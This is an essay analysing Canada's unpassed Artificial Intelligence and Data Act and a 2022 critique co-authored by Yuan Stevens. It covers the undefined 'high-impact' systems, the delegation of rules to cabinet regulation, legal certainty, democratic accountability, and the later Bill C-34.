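# Yuan Stevens's critique of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act: undefined "high-impact" systems and rules left to regulation

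## The bill, the report and the difference between a statute and a regulation

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a Canadian bill that never became law. The government introduced it in June 2022, and it was still before a House of Commons committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Most of its duties applied to those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. The bill left the criteria for "high-impact", and much of what the duties meant in practice, to later regulations. *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* (Tessono, Stevens and colleagues, 2022), a report that the legal researcher Yuan Stevens wrote with five others, was an early critique of the bill. Its objections concern two principles. Legal certainty means that people can know in advance what the law requires of them and what protection it gives them. Democratic accountability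 means that those who make binding rules answer for them to elected representatives and the public.

AIDA was part of Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) describes three new acts in the bill. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have replaced the main privacy rules for Canadian business, which dated from 2000. A second would have set up a tribunal for privacy cases, and AIDA was the third. The privacy and tribunal acts had already been before Parliament as Bill C-11, which died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. AIDA was new, and Tessono and colleagues wrote that it "came as a surprise to the public". The 2021 budget and the minister's mandate letter had mentioned a data commissioner but no AI law for the commissioner to administer.

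### What AIDA would have required

The bill covered only the private sector, and only AI activity in international or interprovincial trade. According to the Library of Parliament's summary, within those limits AIDA covered anyone who designed, developed or managed an AI system or made one available for use, and anyone who processed data about human activities for such a system. It exempted federal government institutions and any product, service or activity under the control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies, and regulations could extend the exemption to other federal or provincial bodies.

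Sections 6 to 12 held the duties. Some applied across the board and others only to high-impact systems.

| Sections | Duty | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Set measures for how data is anonymized and how anonymized data is used | Anyone handling anonymized data in a regulated activity |
| 7 | Assess whether the system is high-impact | Anyone responsible for an AI system |
| 8 and 9 | Identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm or biased output, and check that the measures work | High-impact systems |
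| 10 | Keep records of these measures and of the reasons behind the assessment | Anyone carrying out a regulated activity |
| 11 | Publish a plain-language description of the system and its safeguards | High-impact systems |
| 12 | Notify the minister of actual or likely material harm | High-impact systems |

Under Part 1 of the act, a company whose system was not high-impact would have had to do little more than assess whether it was, record the reasons for its assessment and follow the rules on anonymized data.

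Enforcement began with orders from the minister, who could demand records, require an audit at the company's cost, and order changes in response to its findings. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the people responsible to stop using it. Once the minister filed such an order with the Federal Court, it had the force of an order of that court.

AIDA provided for two kinds of financial penalty. The first was the administrative monetary penalty, which involves no criminal charge. AIDA left cabinet to decide which breaches would draw this penalty and to set the amounts. By contrast, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022), a statement on the bill's consistency with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, notes that the privacy act in the same bill capped its penalties and set criteria for the tribunal to apply. The second kind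 was a fine imposed through prosecution. A company that breached any of sections 6 to 12 could be fined up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater, though due diligence was a defence.

Part 2 of AIDA would have created more serious crimes. One was possessing or using personal information to build or run an AI system while knowing or believing that the information came from a crime. Another was making a system available, without lawful excuse, knowing that it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm, or being reckless about that, if the harm then occurred. A third covered intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss. Companies would have faced fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, and individuals would have faced prison terms of up to five years less a day. None of these crimes depended on whether a system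 was high-impact.

### Who makes a statute and who makes a regulation

A Canadian statute is an Act of Parliament, which the House of Commons, the Senate and the Crown must all approve. Each house debates the bill, studies it in committee, where members can propose amendments, and votes on the final text. The Crown gives its assent last.

A regulation binds people just as an Act does, but Parliament does not vote on it. Instead, an Act, known as the enabling Act, gives someone else the power to make regulations. According to the Privy Council Office's *Guide to Making Federal Acts and Regulations*, the manual for officials who prepare federal laws, this is usually the Governor in Council, meaning the Governor General acting on the advice of ministers (in practice, the cabinet). Sometimes it is a single minister or an agency. Under AIDA, cabinet would have made most of the regulations, and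 the minister would have made those on record-keeping, the timing and form of public descriptions, and notices of harm.

The procedure is mostly administrative. A department drafts the regulation and writes a statement of its expected costs and benefits. Justice Department lawyers check that the enabling Act authorises the text, that it is not an unusual or unexpected use of the power, and that it does not trespass unduly on rights. The government then normally publishes the draft in the *Canada Gazette*, its official journal, and invites comments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Cabinet Directive on Regulation* (2024) sets the standard comment period at 30 days, but allows the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet, to waive this step where no statute requires it. A joint committee of the Senate and the Commons scrutinises regulations at the end of the process, but neither house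 has to approve them first.

A regulation cannot go beyond its enabling Act. Cabinet could not have used regulations to apply AIDA to federal departments, for example, because the Act excluded them.

Governments delegate this way because a statute is a poor place for detail. The Privy Council Office observes that most legislative schemes need regulations to work. Guidance from another parliamentary system, the Queensland Department of the Premier and Cabinet's *Bill or subordinate legislation?*, gives fees as an example of something that changes too often to put in an Act. Regulations also commonly define terms used in an Act, according to the Government of Canada's explainer *Natural Health Products Regulations*.

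There are limits, at least on paper, to what a bill can leave to regulation. The Privy Council Office tells officials to put "matters of fundamental importance" in the bill itself, so that parliamentarians can debate them, and to avoid drafting regulation-making powers more widely than necessary. A minister must specifically ask cabinet, with reasons, for any such power that involves important matters of policy or principle or sets penalties for serious offences. Where regulations are an important part of a new scheme, the Office suggests that officials start drafting or at least summarizing them while they are still writing the bill.

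By these standards, AIDA's reliance on regulations was ordinary, and even leaving a definition to regulation would have been common. But so many of the duties depended on the line between high-impact systems and other systems that it is open to dispute whether that line was a detail or a matter of fundamental importance.

### Stevens and the 2022 report

Stevens holds law degrees from McGill University and the University of Ottawa. A McGill profile, the Centre of Genomics and Policy's *Yuan Stevens*, describes her as a legal and policy advisor on technology and human rights. She has researched AI governance since 2017, when she worked at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, according to the Feminist Media Studio's *Yuan Y. Stevens*. Much of her published work concerns facial recognition. In 2021 she and Ana Brandusescu wrote about weaknesses in Canadian privacy and procurement rules for the technology,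 and in 2022 she was the lead author of a paper on its possible use on Parliament Hill. The AIDA report cites several of her earlier papers and repeats their call for a ban on identifying people by their faces.

The report was published on 2 November 2022, according to a co-publisher's page. Christelle Tessono, Stevens, Momin M. Malik, Sonja Solomun, Supriya Dwivedi and Sam Andrey wrote it, working with the Cybersecure Policy Exchange at Toronto Metropolitan University, McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They welcomed the attempt to regulate AI and made five recommendations.

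The first was public consultation. Tessono and colleagues knew of one consultation on AIDA, with the government's own AI advisory council, and found no public record of what the council had told the government. They wanted Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department behind the bill, to consult formally with researchers, lawyers, community advocates and groups that represent marginalised people.

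They also asked for independent oversight, because the minister would have chosen the bill's AI and Data Commissioner, whose powers would also have depended on the minister. They suggested that the privacy commissioner or a tribunal could do the job. Part of their case was that AIDA let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. They cited a two-year study of environmental audits in India, which found that auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool rather than by the firm they audited.

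Third, they recommended extending AIDA to government institutions. They pointed to the federal police force's unlawful use of Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, and to the defence department's use of two AI hiring services.

The report's fourth recommendation was a single definition of AI for both laws, based on what systems do and not on a list of techniques that a company could claim not to use. The privacy act covered an "automated decision system" that assists or replaces human judgment, while AIDA covered an "artificial intelligence system" that processes data related to human activities. A system that made a kind of decision no human had ever made might therefore fall outside the privacy act, and one that processed data about non-human activities might fall outside AIDA.

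The longest part of the report was about human rights. Tessono and colleagues wanted to ban certain uses outright, including social scoring by public authorities and systems that exploit children or disabled people. They also wanted strong default protections for children, and rights to object to automated processing of personal data and to appeal decisions that involve algorithms.

The report's five recommendations do not include having Parliament define "high-impact" in the statute. Its comments on the term and on rules left to regulation are scattered through the text. In the oversight section, it notes that the duty to mitigate risk depended on regulations that nobody had yet written. Endnote 44 covers companies that classify their own systems, endnote 52 the rules on anonymized data, and endnote 61 the bill's categories of violation. In endnote 43, the report also criticizes an undefined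 term, "significant impact", but that term comes from the privacy act.

A reader also can't attribute any of these passages to Stevens alone, because all six authors put their names to the whole text. According to the first endnote, the views are theirs and not their institutions'. They credit some points to other people, such as law professor Teresa Scassa's objection that AIDA addressed a system's impact and not its risk.

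Later texts also need careful attribution. *How To Fix Canada's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (Solomun and Tessono, 2022), a summary of the report for the website Tech Policy Press, states most plainly that AIDA left "high impact system" for future regulation to define. Stevens did not sign it. A November 2023 brief that builds on the report comes from the McGill centre and the Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, and its arguments are theirs. Stevens did publish her own op-ed on Canada's AI law, which the Feminist Media Studio lists under *The Hill Times* for May 2024; its title begins "For Canada to Be a Global Human Rights Leader".

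### The end of the bill

Bill C-27 moved slowly. The Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) records six days of second-reading debate between November 2022 and April 2023, when the House sent the bill to committee after two votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. The Standing Committee on Industry and Technology began hearings that September. ISED had by then issued a companion document on its plans for the regulations, and in November the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent the committee the text of proposed amendments to AIDA. The committee met on the bill 34 times, last on 26 September 2024, and never sent it back to the House.

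Prorogation on 6 January 2025 ended the session and every government bill that had not passed. Canada still had no comprehensive AI law when the law firm Osler published *Finding the balance* (2026), while ISED was consulting on a new national strategy. The June 2026 strategy contained no general replacement for AIDA.

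## The undefined term and the objection from legal certainty

As tabled, AIDA defined a high-impact system as any AI system that met criteria "established in regulations", but no such regulations existed. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer who quotes the definition in a blog post, observes that it left every system AIDA might regulate to be defined later. In the House of Commons in March 2023, the MP Elizabeth May complained of tautology and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?" (debate record, openparliament.ca).

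The rest of the bill did not clarify the term. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) compares the original text with the government's later changes. The original section 36 allowed cabinet to establish the criteria but did not require it to, and provided no factors or examples to guide it. Until cabinet acted, no system could legally count as high-impact, however dangerous it was.

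### What the bill fixed and what it left open

Some duties were much closer to complete than others.

| Section | What the bill fixed | What it left to regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 6, anonymized data | Have measures for anonymizing data and for using or managing it | What the measures must be |
| 7, self-assessment | Assess whether the system is high-impact | The criteria, and how to carry out the assessment |
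| 8, risk mitigation | Have measures to identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm or biased output | What the measures must be |
| 9, monitoring | Have measures to check that the mitigation is in place and works | What the measures must be |
| 10, records | Describe the measures, and the reasons for the assessment, in general terms | How to keep these records, and which others to keep |
| 11, publication | Publish a plain-language description of the system's use, its output and the mitigation measures | When and how to publish, and any further content |
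| 12, notice of harm | Notify the minister as soon as feasible if material harm results or is likely | What counts as material harm, and the details of the notice |

A company could have written most of the public description under section 11 from the statute alone. Section 8 was far less specific, so the company would have known that it needed measures against harm and bias, but not whether that meant statistical testing, human review of each decision or a written policy.

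The bill did define harm and biased output. Harm meant physical or psychological harm to an individual, economic loss, or damage to someone's property. Biased output meant output that treated someone worse, without justification, on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, sex, age or disability. But regulations could settle what counted as a justification, and Charland and colleagues point out that the bill never defined "serious harm".

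Sookman slightly overstates the problem in writing that the bill left all of the obligations to future regulations, since it did set out what companies had to consider. But section 11, the most complete of the duties, applied only to high-impact systems, which the bill left undefined. A company could have quickly drafted the public description that section 11 required, but it could not know whether it would need one.

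### The argument from certainty

The objection is that the duties in sections 8, 9, 11 and 12 applied only to high-impact systems, but the statute did not set out which systems counted as high-impact. A company therefore could not tell from the statute whether those duties would bind it, and someone whose loan application went through an AI system could not tell whether they would protect her.

Tessono and colleagues come closest to setting the argument out in this order in endnote 61, where they write that undefined terms leave the public with "little ability to understand" how the law would deal with risks to human rights. Liauw and Krishnamurthy give a fuller version in *Planned Obsolescence* (2023), a report from the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), a law clinic at the University of Ottawa. It cites the 2022 report but credits Stevens only for the layout.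 They argue that without a clear definition, individuals and businesses would find it hard to know whether the Act covered their systems, and they call on Parliament to define the term in the statute.

They suggest defining high-impact systems as those with "a high or substantial impact on the rights of Canadians". This definition has some merit because it names rights as the thing to protect, but a company unsure whether its product was high-impact would be about as unsure whether its impact was substantial. They also make a more useful request, that the statute contain criteria for judging impact so that a small business does not have to consult an Act, a set of regulations and a government explainer to classify one product.

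The endnotes of the 2022 report give three more examples of content missing from AIDA, some stronger than others. Endnote 61 concerns the "minor", "serious" and "very serious" violations for which a company might have to pay an administrative penalty. Section 29 left cabinet to sort breaches into these categories, so readers of the statute could not tell whether failing to report harm, for example, would be minor or very serious. The complaint is fair, but the arrangement is not unusual in Canadian law. Sookman describes a similar one under the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act, where regulations set penalties according to the gravity of the breach.

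The missing rules on anonymized data, the subject of endnote 52, matter more. Tessono and colleagues cite a 2019 study in *Nature Communications* in which researchers could use 15 demographic attributes to re-identify 99.98% of people in an otherwise anonymous sample. If weak anonymization protects almost nobody, people's protection depends entirely on the standard for anonymization, and AIDA did not set one. This gap was also unrelated to the high-impact label, which section 6 did not use.

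Endnote 43 discusses the companion privacy act, which gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions with a "significant impact" on them but did not define the phrase. Although "significant impact" is vague, a court could have given the words their ordinary meaning and built up examples case by case. It could not have done the same for "high-impact system", because the bill left that term to be defined by regulation.

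### Companies that classify their own systems

Section 7 left each company to decide whether its own system was high-impact. In endnote 44, Tessono and colleagues argue that this could discourage companies from classifying their systems that way. The minister could order a company to stop using a dangerous system only if the system was high-impact, and they read the bill as making that depend on the company's own classification. On that reading, a company could have avoided such an order by not classifying its system as high-impact.

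The bill's wording does not support this reading. The power in section 17 applied to any high-impact system, and a system was high-impact if it met the criteria, whatever its provider called it. The minister could also check a company's assessment. Section 13 allowed the minister to demand the written reasons for it without first having evidence of a breach, and the audit power in section 15 covered suspected breaches of section 7. A company that wrongly classed its system as lower-impact risked prosecution for neglecting the duties that applied to high-impact systems.

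Still, the minister had to know which companies to ask. The bill required companies to publish a description of a high-impact system and report material harm. A company that decided its system was not high-impact did neither, and kept its reasons on file until the minister asked for them. If the minister did ask, the company could argue that a careful assessment amounted to due diligence, and looser criteria would make that argument easier.

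A hypothetical Toronto firm sells résumé-screening software to employers across Canada. The software scores applicants, and recruiters read only the fifty résumés with the highest scores. AIDA would have applied because the software processes data about human activities to make recommendations and the firm sells it across provincial borders. In June 2022 the firm's lawyer could have told the firm that section 7 would require it to assess whether the software was a high-impact system, but not whether it was one.

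Suppose cabinet later adopted a criterion such as "a significant effect on a person's livelihood". The firm might reason that recruiters make the hiring decisions and that its software only sorts applications. It records this reasoning, publishes nothing and keeps selling the software. Suppose also that the software has learned to score applicants lower for gaps in employment, and so ranks many mothers near the bottom. Rejected applicants have no public description of the software. The minister hears of the problem, if at all, from a journalist or a former employee, and only then orders an audit.

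The power in section 17 would probably have mattered little to this firm. It required a serious risk of imminent harm, and AIDA treated biased output separately from harm. Sookman notes that the section did not mention bias, so the minister would have had to argue that losing a chance at a job was an economic loss. The firm's stronger reason to avoid the high-impact label would have been the everyday cost of mitigating bias, monitoring the results and publishing a description. Federal or provincial human rights law would still have protected applicants, but they would first have had to suspect that the software was discriminating.

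A definition that named hiring would have made the firm's excuse much harder to defend. Austin and colleagues show that the list of uses the government proposed in November 2023 included hiring. But a definition alone would not have changed who made the first assessment.

### Impact, risk and the European list

AIDA sorted systems by impact, whereas the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, sorts them by risk. Teresa Scassa's objection, which Tessono and colleagues adopt, rests on this difference. Impact is how much a system affects people, while risk also depends on how likely it is to go wrong. A test of impact alone would cover a program that helps decide who receives a kidney transplant, even if it almost never errs. It could miss a bank's chatbot that often misstates a small fee, because the effect on any one customer is small, though the losses may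 add up.

It is hard to say how much this matters, because the criteria did not exist. Cabinet could have made likelihood one of them. Section 8 would also have required companies to assess risk, but only for systems already classified as high-impact.

The European Act also uses "risk" loosely, without requiring companies to calculate a probability and compare it with a threshold. Liauw and Krishnamurthy describe the proposal as having four levels, from banned uses to those with low or minimal risk. The high-risk level covered certain products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys, and a list of other uses, including hiring. Tessono and colleagues favoured this kind of gradation, and wrote that dealing with unacceptable uses required more than AIDA's "two-tiered system".

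In practice, the résumé-screening firm could have found recruitment on the European list years before the law applied, and so known roughly how the law would treat it.

The list still allows self-classification. Under Article 6 of the Act, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* reproduces, a provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list. But the provider must document that assessment before putting the system on the market, register, and give the documentation to the authorities on request. AIDA as tabled also required a record and allowed the minister to demand it. But it had no register, so the minister would have had no list of companies that had decided the main duties did not apply to them. That difference seems to me more important for the incentive problem than the definition.

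The European list did not settle every case either. Article 6 also required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026 with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk.

### Certainty for business and certainty for the public

Sookman and the 2022 report both object that AIDA leaves "high-impact" undefined, but they mostly fear different consequences. Sookman worries that the government could define the term to mean almost anything. He compares the bill to a box of puzzle pieces with no picture on the lid. He argues that the definition of an AI system was broad enough to include basic cruise control and that the definition of harm had no minimum, so AIDA could apply to a robot vacuum cleaner that might knock over a flower pot. He also worries about heavy penalties, overlap with existing product-safety law and the effect on innovation.

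Sookman's flower pot example is a little unfair to the bill. A trivial harm would not by itself have triggered the main duties, because the system first had to meet the criteria for high impact. But Sookman is right that the bill would have let cabinet write criteria that covered the vacuum cleaner.

Tessono and colleagues differ from Sookman in emphasis, as they worry more that the law would cover too little. Their examples are facial recognition, systems that profile children and tools used in criminal justice, and their concern is for the people subjected to these systems. They also care about predictability for its own sake, as their objection to the bill's two definitions of AI shows. Sookman also asks whether AIDA would fail the public by exempting government.

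It does affect what would count as a remedy. A short, precise definition that left out hiring would have given certainty to both the résumé-screening firm and its applicants, who would have known that the main duties did not protect them. A complaint about legal certainty can't by itself show that the law should cover more systems, so Tessono and colleagues need their separate argument about human rights to show that.

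### Could the certainty have come later?

The simplest reply to the objection is that a law need not be certain until it applies. Under section 41 of the original bill, cabinet would have decided when each provision came into force. It could have written the criteria, given companies time to prepare and only then brought the duties into effect. If it had brought them into effect without any criteria, no company could have broken the duties that depended on the "high-impact" label, so none could have been fined for misjudging what the term meant.

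I think this reply succeeds against the strictest form of the objection, that AIDA would have punished people under a rule they could not know. It is a weaker answer for a company that must decide this year what to build. In the op-ed *AI regulation in Canada is moving forward*, Hadfield, Arai and Gazendam of the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute say the government expected the regulations to take two years. They support leaving the details to regulation because technology changes faster than statutes, but argue that a two-year wait would undo most of the benefit.

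Their point about the pace of technology is serious. A list that Parliament wrote in June 2022 would have predated ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. Tessono and colleagues share this concern, since they ask for "future-proof" definitions and object to lists of techniques. A list of uses should last longer than a list of techniques. Employers screened job applicants before machine learning and will presumably do so with whatever replaces it.

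Parliament also had an option between a closed list and no definition. Sookman points to the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act, which defines "danger to human health or safety" in the statute and has more than 35 regulations under it for particular products. The definition guides what the regulations can cover, and the government can add a regulation when a new product appears. AIDA could have stated what made an impact high and left the particular systems to regulation. The need for flexibility therefore justifies leaving many details to regulation, but it does not explain why AIDA contained no criteria.

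Hadfield and colleagues also argue, against those who wanted Canada to hold off on an AI law, that companies would face uncertainty without one too. Their example is a company whose model decides which applicants receive loans. The company already faces legal risk for discrimination, but it does not know what it must do about bias in the model. It can shelve the product or sell it and risk the consequences, and it would remain in that position while Canada waited for a better bill.

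Their remedy is a "safe harbour", a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets minimum standards for the time being. If a certified auditor examined the loan model and declared it fair, the company could put it on the market. The government could start by quickly making a few regulations to certify auditors, while it spent two years on the fuller rules. AIDA as tabled offered a due diligence defence, but a company could use it only after being prosecuted.

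A safe harbour would have been more certain to help the lender than the borrowers. The borrowers' protection would have depended on how the auditor defined "fair", and Tessono and colleagues show in an appendix how widely definitions could differ. They ask whether output is biased if it accurately reflects an unequal society, and who should decide. Postal codes, for instance, can stand in for race in credit decisions even when the model isn't given an applicant's race. Someone would have had to decide whether the loan model could use postal codes before an auditor could certify it.

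## Rules made by the executive and the objection from democratic accountability

Section 36 of AIDA would have let cabinet decide by regulation, without a vote in Parliament, what counted as a justification for biased output. Cabinet could therefore have decided whether a lender could use data that tracks race, such as postal codes. Tessono and colleagues objected because they feared that the people most exposed to harm would have no say, though a lender that only wanted a clear rule might not have minded who wrote it.

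Their argument fills two sentences of the report's section on consultation and relies on points from elsewhere in the text. In full, it has five steps:

1. Regulations would contain the rules that mattered most in practice.
2. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry would write those regulations.
3. The minister would therefore decide whether to consult anyone, and whom.
4. The government had already introduced the bill without consulting the public.
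5. The regulations might therefore ignore the public, and marginalised communities in particular.

The conclusion is modest because it concerns what could happen, not what the minister intended. The claim that the important rules would be made by regulation is also sound for most of the duties, because AIDA left both the meaning of "high-impact" and the content of the safeguards to regulation. The claims about the minister and consultation need more checking.

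### Cabinet or the minister

Section 36 would have given cabinet, rather than the minister, the formal power to make most of the regulations. That power covered the criteria for high-impact systems, the measures for anonymizing data and reducing risk, the meaning of "material harm" and the qualifications of auditors. Cabinet would also have designed the administrative penalty scheme and chosen which other public bodies to exempt.

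The minister's own list, in section 37, was short and mostly covered clerical matters, such as the form of records and notices. Charland and colleagues describe the same division. Tessono and colleagues support their claim with an endnote that cites only the definitions of "Minister" in AIDA and the privacy act. Those definitions identify the minister but not who makes regulations.

In November 2022, the MP Dan Albas complained that the bill gave one minister sole responsibility for a wide variety of regulations, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He wanted Parliament to set the parameters.

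The mistake only slightly weakens the argument. ISED would have drafted the regulations, and its minister would have taken them to cabinet. Other ministers could have objected there, as a labour minister might have if the criteria left out hiring. But cabinet meets in private, and its members belong to the same government.

Neither cabinet nor the minister would have needed a vote in Parliament to make the regulations. This mattered more than usual in 2022 because the governing Liberals held a minority of seats and needed another party's support to pass Bill C-27.

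### Consultation and scrutiny

The Treasury Board's directive normally requires a comment period on draft regulations, so the minister could not simply have skipped consultation. But the directive is a cabinet policy, not a statute, and AIDA did not require a comment period, so the Treasury Board could have waived the requirement. Someone who had no chance to comment would have been unlikely to persuade a court to strike down the regulation for that reason.

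Other parts of the process do have the force of law. The Statutory Instruments Act requires the government to register regulations and, with some exceptions, publish them in the *Canada Gazette*, but only after it has made them. The same Act allows the joint committee of the Senate and the Commons that reviews regulations to propose that the government revoke one. Each house automatically adopts the proposal after 15 sitting days unless a minister moves to reject it, and if both houses adopt it, the government must revoke the regulation.

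However, the committee reviews whether a regulation is lawful and properly made, not whether it is good policy. If cabinet had adopted criteria that left out résumé-screening software, the committee would have had no obvious ground to object, because AIDA did not require cabinet to include hiring.

The committee would not have seen most of the minister's orders to individual companies. Section 21, which Austin and colleagues reproduce, exempted orders to hand over records or carry out an audit from the Statutory Instruments Act. That exemption is reasonable for an order to one company. Section 21 did not cover orders to stop using a dangerous system, so the committee could still have reviewed those.

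Tessono and colleagues also write that Bill C-27 "did not have any public consultations". This claim is too broad. Charland and colleagues trace the bill's background to consultations that began in June 2018 and led to the Digital Charter, a set of ten principles for the digital economy. ISED later published a discussion paper on reforming privacy law. The consultations and the paper fed into the bill's privacy act, but AIDA had no comparable preparation, even though ISED had recently consulted the public on foreign investment, quantum technology and bankruptcy law.

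The government's silence before it introduced AIDA is only weak evidence of how it would have made the regulations, because governments usually keep a bill confidential until they introduce it but normally publish regulations in draft before making them.

But a comment period mostly helps people who know about it. A firm that sells résumé-screening software might pay a lawyer to read the *Gazette*, while the applicants its software ranks near the bottom may not know the software exists. This is the best reason for the formal consultation Tessono and colleagues recommend, in which ISED would have sought out community advocates and groups representing marginalised people.

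They also endorse an easier step suggested by the economist and journalist Erica Ifill, which was for ISED to publish its internal analysis of how AIDA would affect different groups (known in the federal government as a GBA+ analysis). Readers could then have seen whether the department had considered these groups before it asked for the power to write rules that would affect them.

### A department that promotes the industry

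ISED funds and promotes the AI industry that it would have regulated. Tessono and colleagues quote Mardi Witzel, an associate at the company NuEnergy.ai, who asked how such a ministry could be "an impartial enforcer". *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (2025), by Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber, also criticises ISED for trying to both regulate and promote AI. Brandusescu had written with Stevens before, so the two critiques are not entirely independent.

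Witzel's question is about enforcement, but the conflict of interest seems more serious when a department writes the rules. An official who enforces criteria set by Parliament has limited room to favour a company, but one who drafts the criteria can leave the company's product out of them, so that the company complies without doing anything. This could happen without anyone at ISED acting in bad faith, because officials who work closely with AI companies may hear more about the cost of a rule than about the harm it would prevent.

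Contact with industry also has advantages, because officials who know the companies are more likely to write rules that work. And a regulator can operate close to an economic ministry without losing its independence. Tessono and colleagues give the example of the Competition Bureau, which belongs to ISED's portfolio. Cabinet appoints its commissioner, who enforces four statutes and does not report directly to the minister. This suggests that the commissioner's appointment and powers matter more to the Bureau's independence than which department it belongs to.

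AIDA's AI and Data Commissioner would have had much less protection. Section 33 allowed, but did not require, the minister to designate a senior official as commissioner. The commissioner would have held only the powers the minister chose to delegate, which could not include the power to make regulations. This dependence on the minister weakens the case for trusting AIDA's enforcement, but it hardly affects the question of who would have written the rules.

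The bill also allowed the minister to set up an advisory committee and to decide whether to publish its advice. Tessono and colleagues object that the committee would have had no published terms of reference, no investigators and no enforcement power. It might also have duplicated the AI advisory council the government created in 2019.

Their own proposal is a commissioner who is an independent agent of Parliament, together with an independent tribunal to impose penalties and set out good practice for audits. They suggest three ways to arrange independent oversight:

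- give the privacy commissioner the powers of a regulator, including the power to start investigations;
- create a new tribunal to administer and enforce AIDA;
- extend the privacy tribunal that Bill C-27 already provided for, which would avoid duplication.

In support of a stronger privacy commissioner, they cite the Canadian Food Inspection Agency, which investigates outbreaks and coordinates recalls. It is an odd model of independence, since they say in an endnote that ministers hold the power to order mandatory recalls. The agency is a better example of a regulator that acts before someone complains.

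Independence can also weaken democratic accountability. MPs can question a minister in the House and voters can remove the government, but neither has such power over the members of a tribunal. Tessono and colleagues want an oversight body, with seats for civil society, that could propose laws and regulations as well as enforce them. This would involve affected people in the drafting and reduce ISED's conflict of interest, but it would not give elected representatives more control over the rules unless the body had to bring its proposals to Parliament.

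### The case for delegation

The usual arguments for regulations are speed, expertise and easy revision. Bill C-27 supports the argument for speed, since it spent two and a half years in the House of Commons without passing. If AIDA had contained every detailed rule, correcting any of them would have required another bill.

A department can also employ engineers and test a draft rule on several companies before settling the wording. MPs on a committee have less time and many other subjects to cover. If a rule turns out to cover harmless software, cabinet can fix it without waiting for time in Parliament.

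But cabinet can weaken a rule as easily as it can improve one. If the first set of criteria had covered hiring, a later government could have removed it by regulation, without a vote by MPs. The need for expertise also doesn't explain why the bill contained so little detail, because ISED's experts could have drafted criteria to include in the bill for Parliament to debate. Regulations are fast only once officials have written them, and the government expected AIDA's to take about two years.

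Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argued for urgency in testimony to the industry committee in February 2024, asking MPs to pass the bill with amendments. His plea looks stronger in hindsight, because no act was passed. But Bengio wanted changes too, so he was not defending the bill as tabled. Someone who accepted that Canada needed a law quickly could still have asked for it to include a page of criteria.

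### The "blank cheque" and parliamentary approval

The legal scholars Maroussia Lévesque and Florian Martin-Bariteau called AIDA a "blank cheque" to the government. The phrase exaggerates a little, because cabinet could not have extended the act to federal departments or purely local activity, or raised the maximum fines for offences. But the bill gave cabinet no factors to weigh when choosing the criteria for high-impact systems, and it set no maximum for administrative penalties.

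This objection concerns how Parliament would have used its power, and it does not mean the bill was unconstitutional. Canadian courts have long accepted broad delegation. In *Re Gray* (1918), for example, the Supreme Court upheld a wartime order cabinet had made under a sweeping statutory power.

If the bill had defined a high-impact system, opposition parties could have proposed an amendment to the definition. They have less control over a definition set by regulation. A defender of AIDA could reply that ministers are elected too, and that the House can bring down a government whose regulations it dislikes, but opposition parties are unlikely to force an election over the definition of a high-impact system.

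Sookman offers a middle course, in which the statute sets out principles and Parliament approves the regulations made under them. A court or the joint committee could then judge a regulation against those principles. If AIDA had required cabinet to consider effects on people's livelihoods, for instance, criteria that ignored hiring might have been open to a legal challenge.

An approval vote would also give MPs a say on policy, and in a minority Parliament the government would have had to win over at least one other party. But approval votes cause delay. They also tend to be all or nothing, so MPs might have to accept a bad criterion to keep several good ones, and a majority government could expect to win every time. A sensible version would require a vote only for the criteria that determine which systems the law covers, and leave matters such as the format of records to the ordinary process.

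Even then, rejected job applicants would have had no guaranteed hearing, because Parliament could have voted without consulting them. AIDA could have addressed the concern that Tessono and colleagues raise most simply by requiring the government to publish draft regulations and consult the people they would affect. The Treasury Board could not have waived that requirement, because it would have been in the statute.

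### Bill C-34

A newer bill includes a duty of this kind for some of its rules. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced in June 2026, covers social media and AI chatbots. It settles more in the statute than AIDA did, since it defines "chatbot service" and lists seven kinds of harmful content. But cabinet would decide which chatbots the main duties apply to, by setting a minimum number of users or by designating smaller services that pose a significant risk of harm. A new Digital Safety Commission would make regulations on the measures that operators must take against harmful content, crises and harmful behaviour by chatbots. According to a legal bulletin on Mondaq, it would have to publish drafts of these regulations in the *Canada Gazette* for public comment. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Rachael Thomas still saw "big questions" about the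 scope of the commission's authority, as Collins (2026) reports in *MPs eager to move forward on C-34*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the scope of the bill's obligations as "largely unknown" because so much depends on regulations. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, says in Ridder (2026), *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, that the bill is a good start but that its effectiveness depends heavily on how the government works out the details.

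## How the government answered in 2023

The government replied to AIDA's critics twice in 2023. ISED published a companion document on 13 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Companion Document for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023). In the autumn, the minister outlined proposed amendments and then presented them in full.

### The companion document

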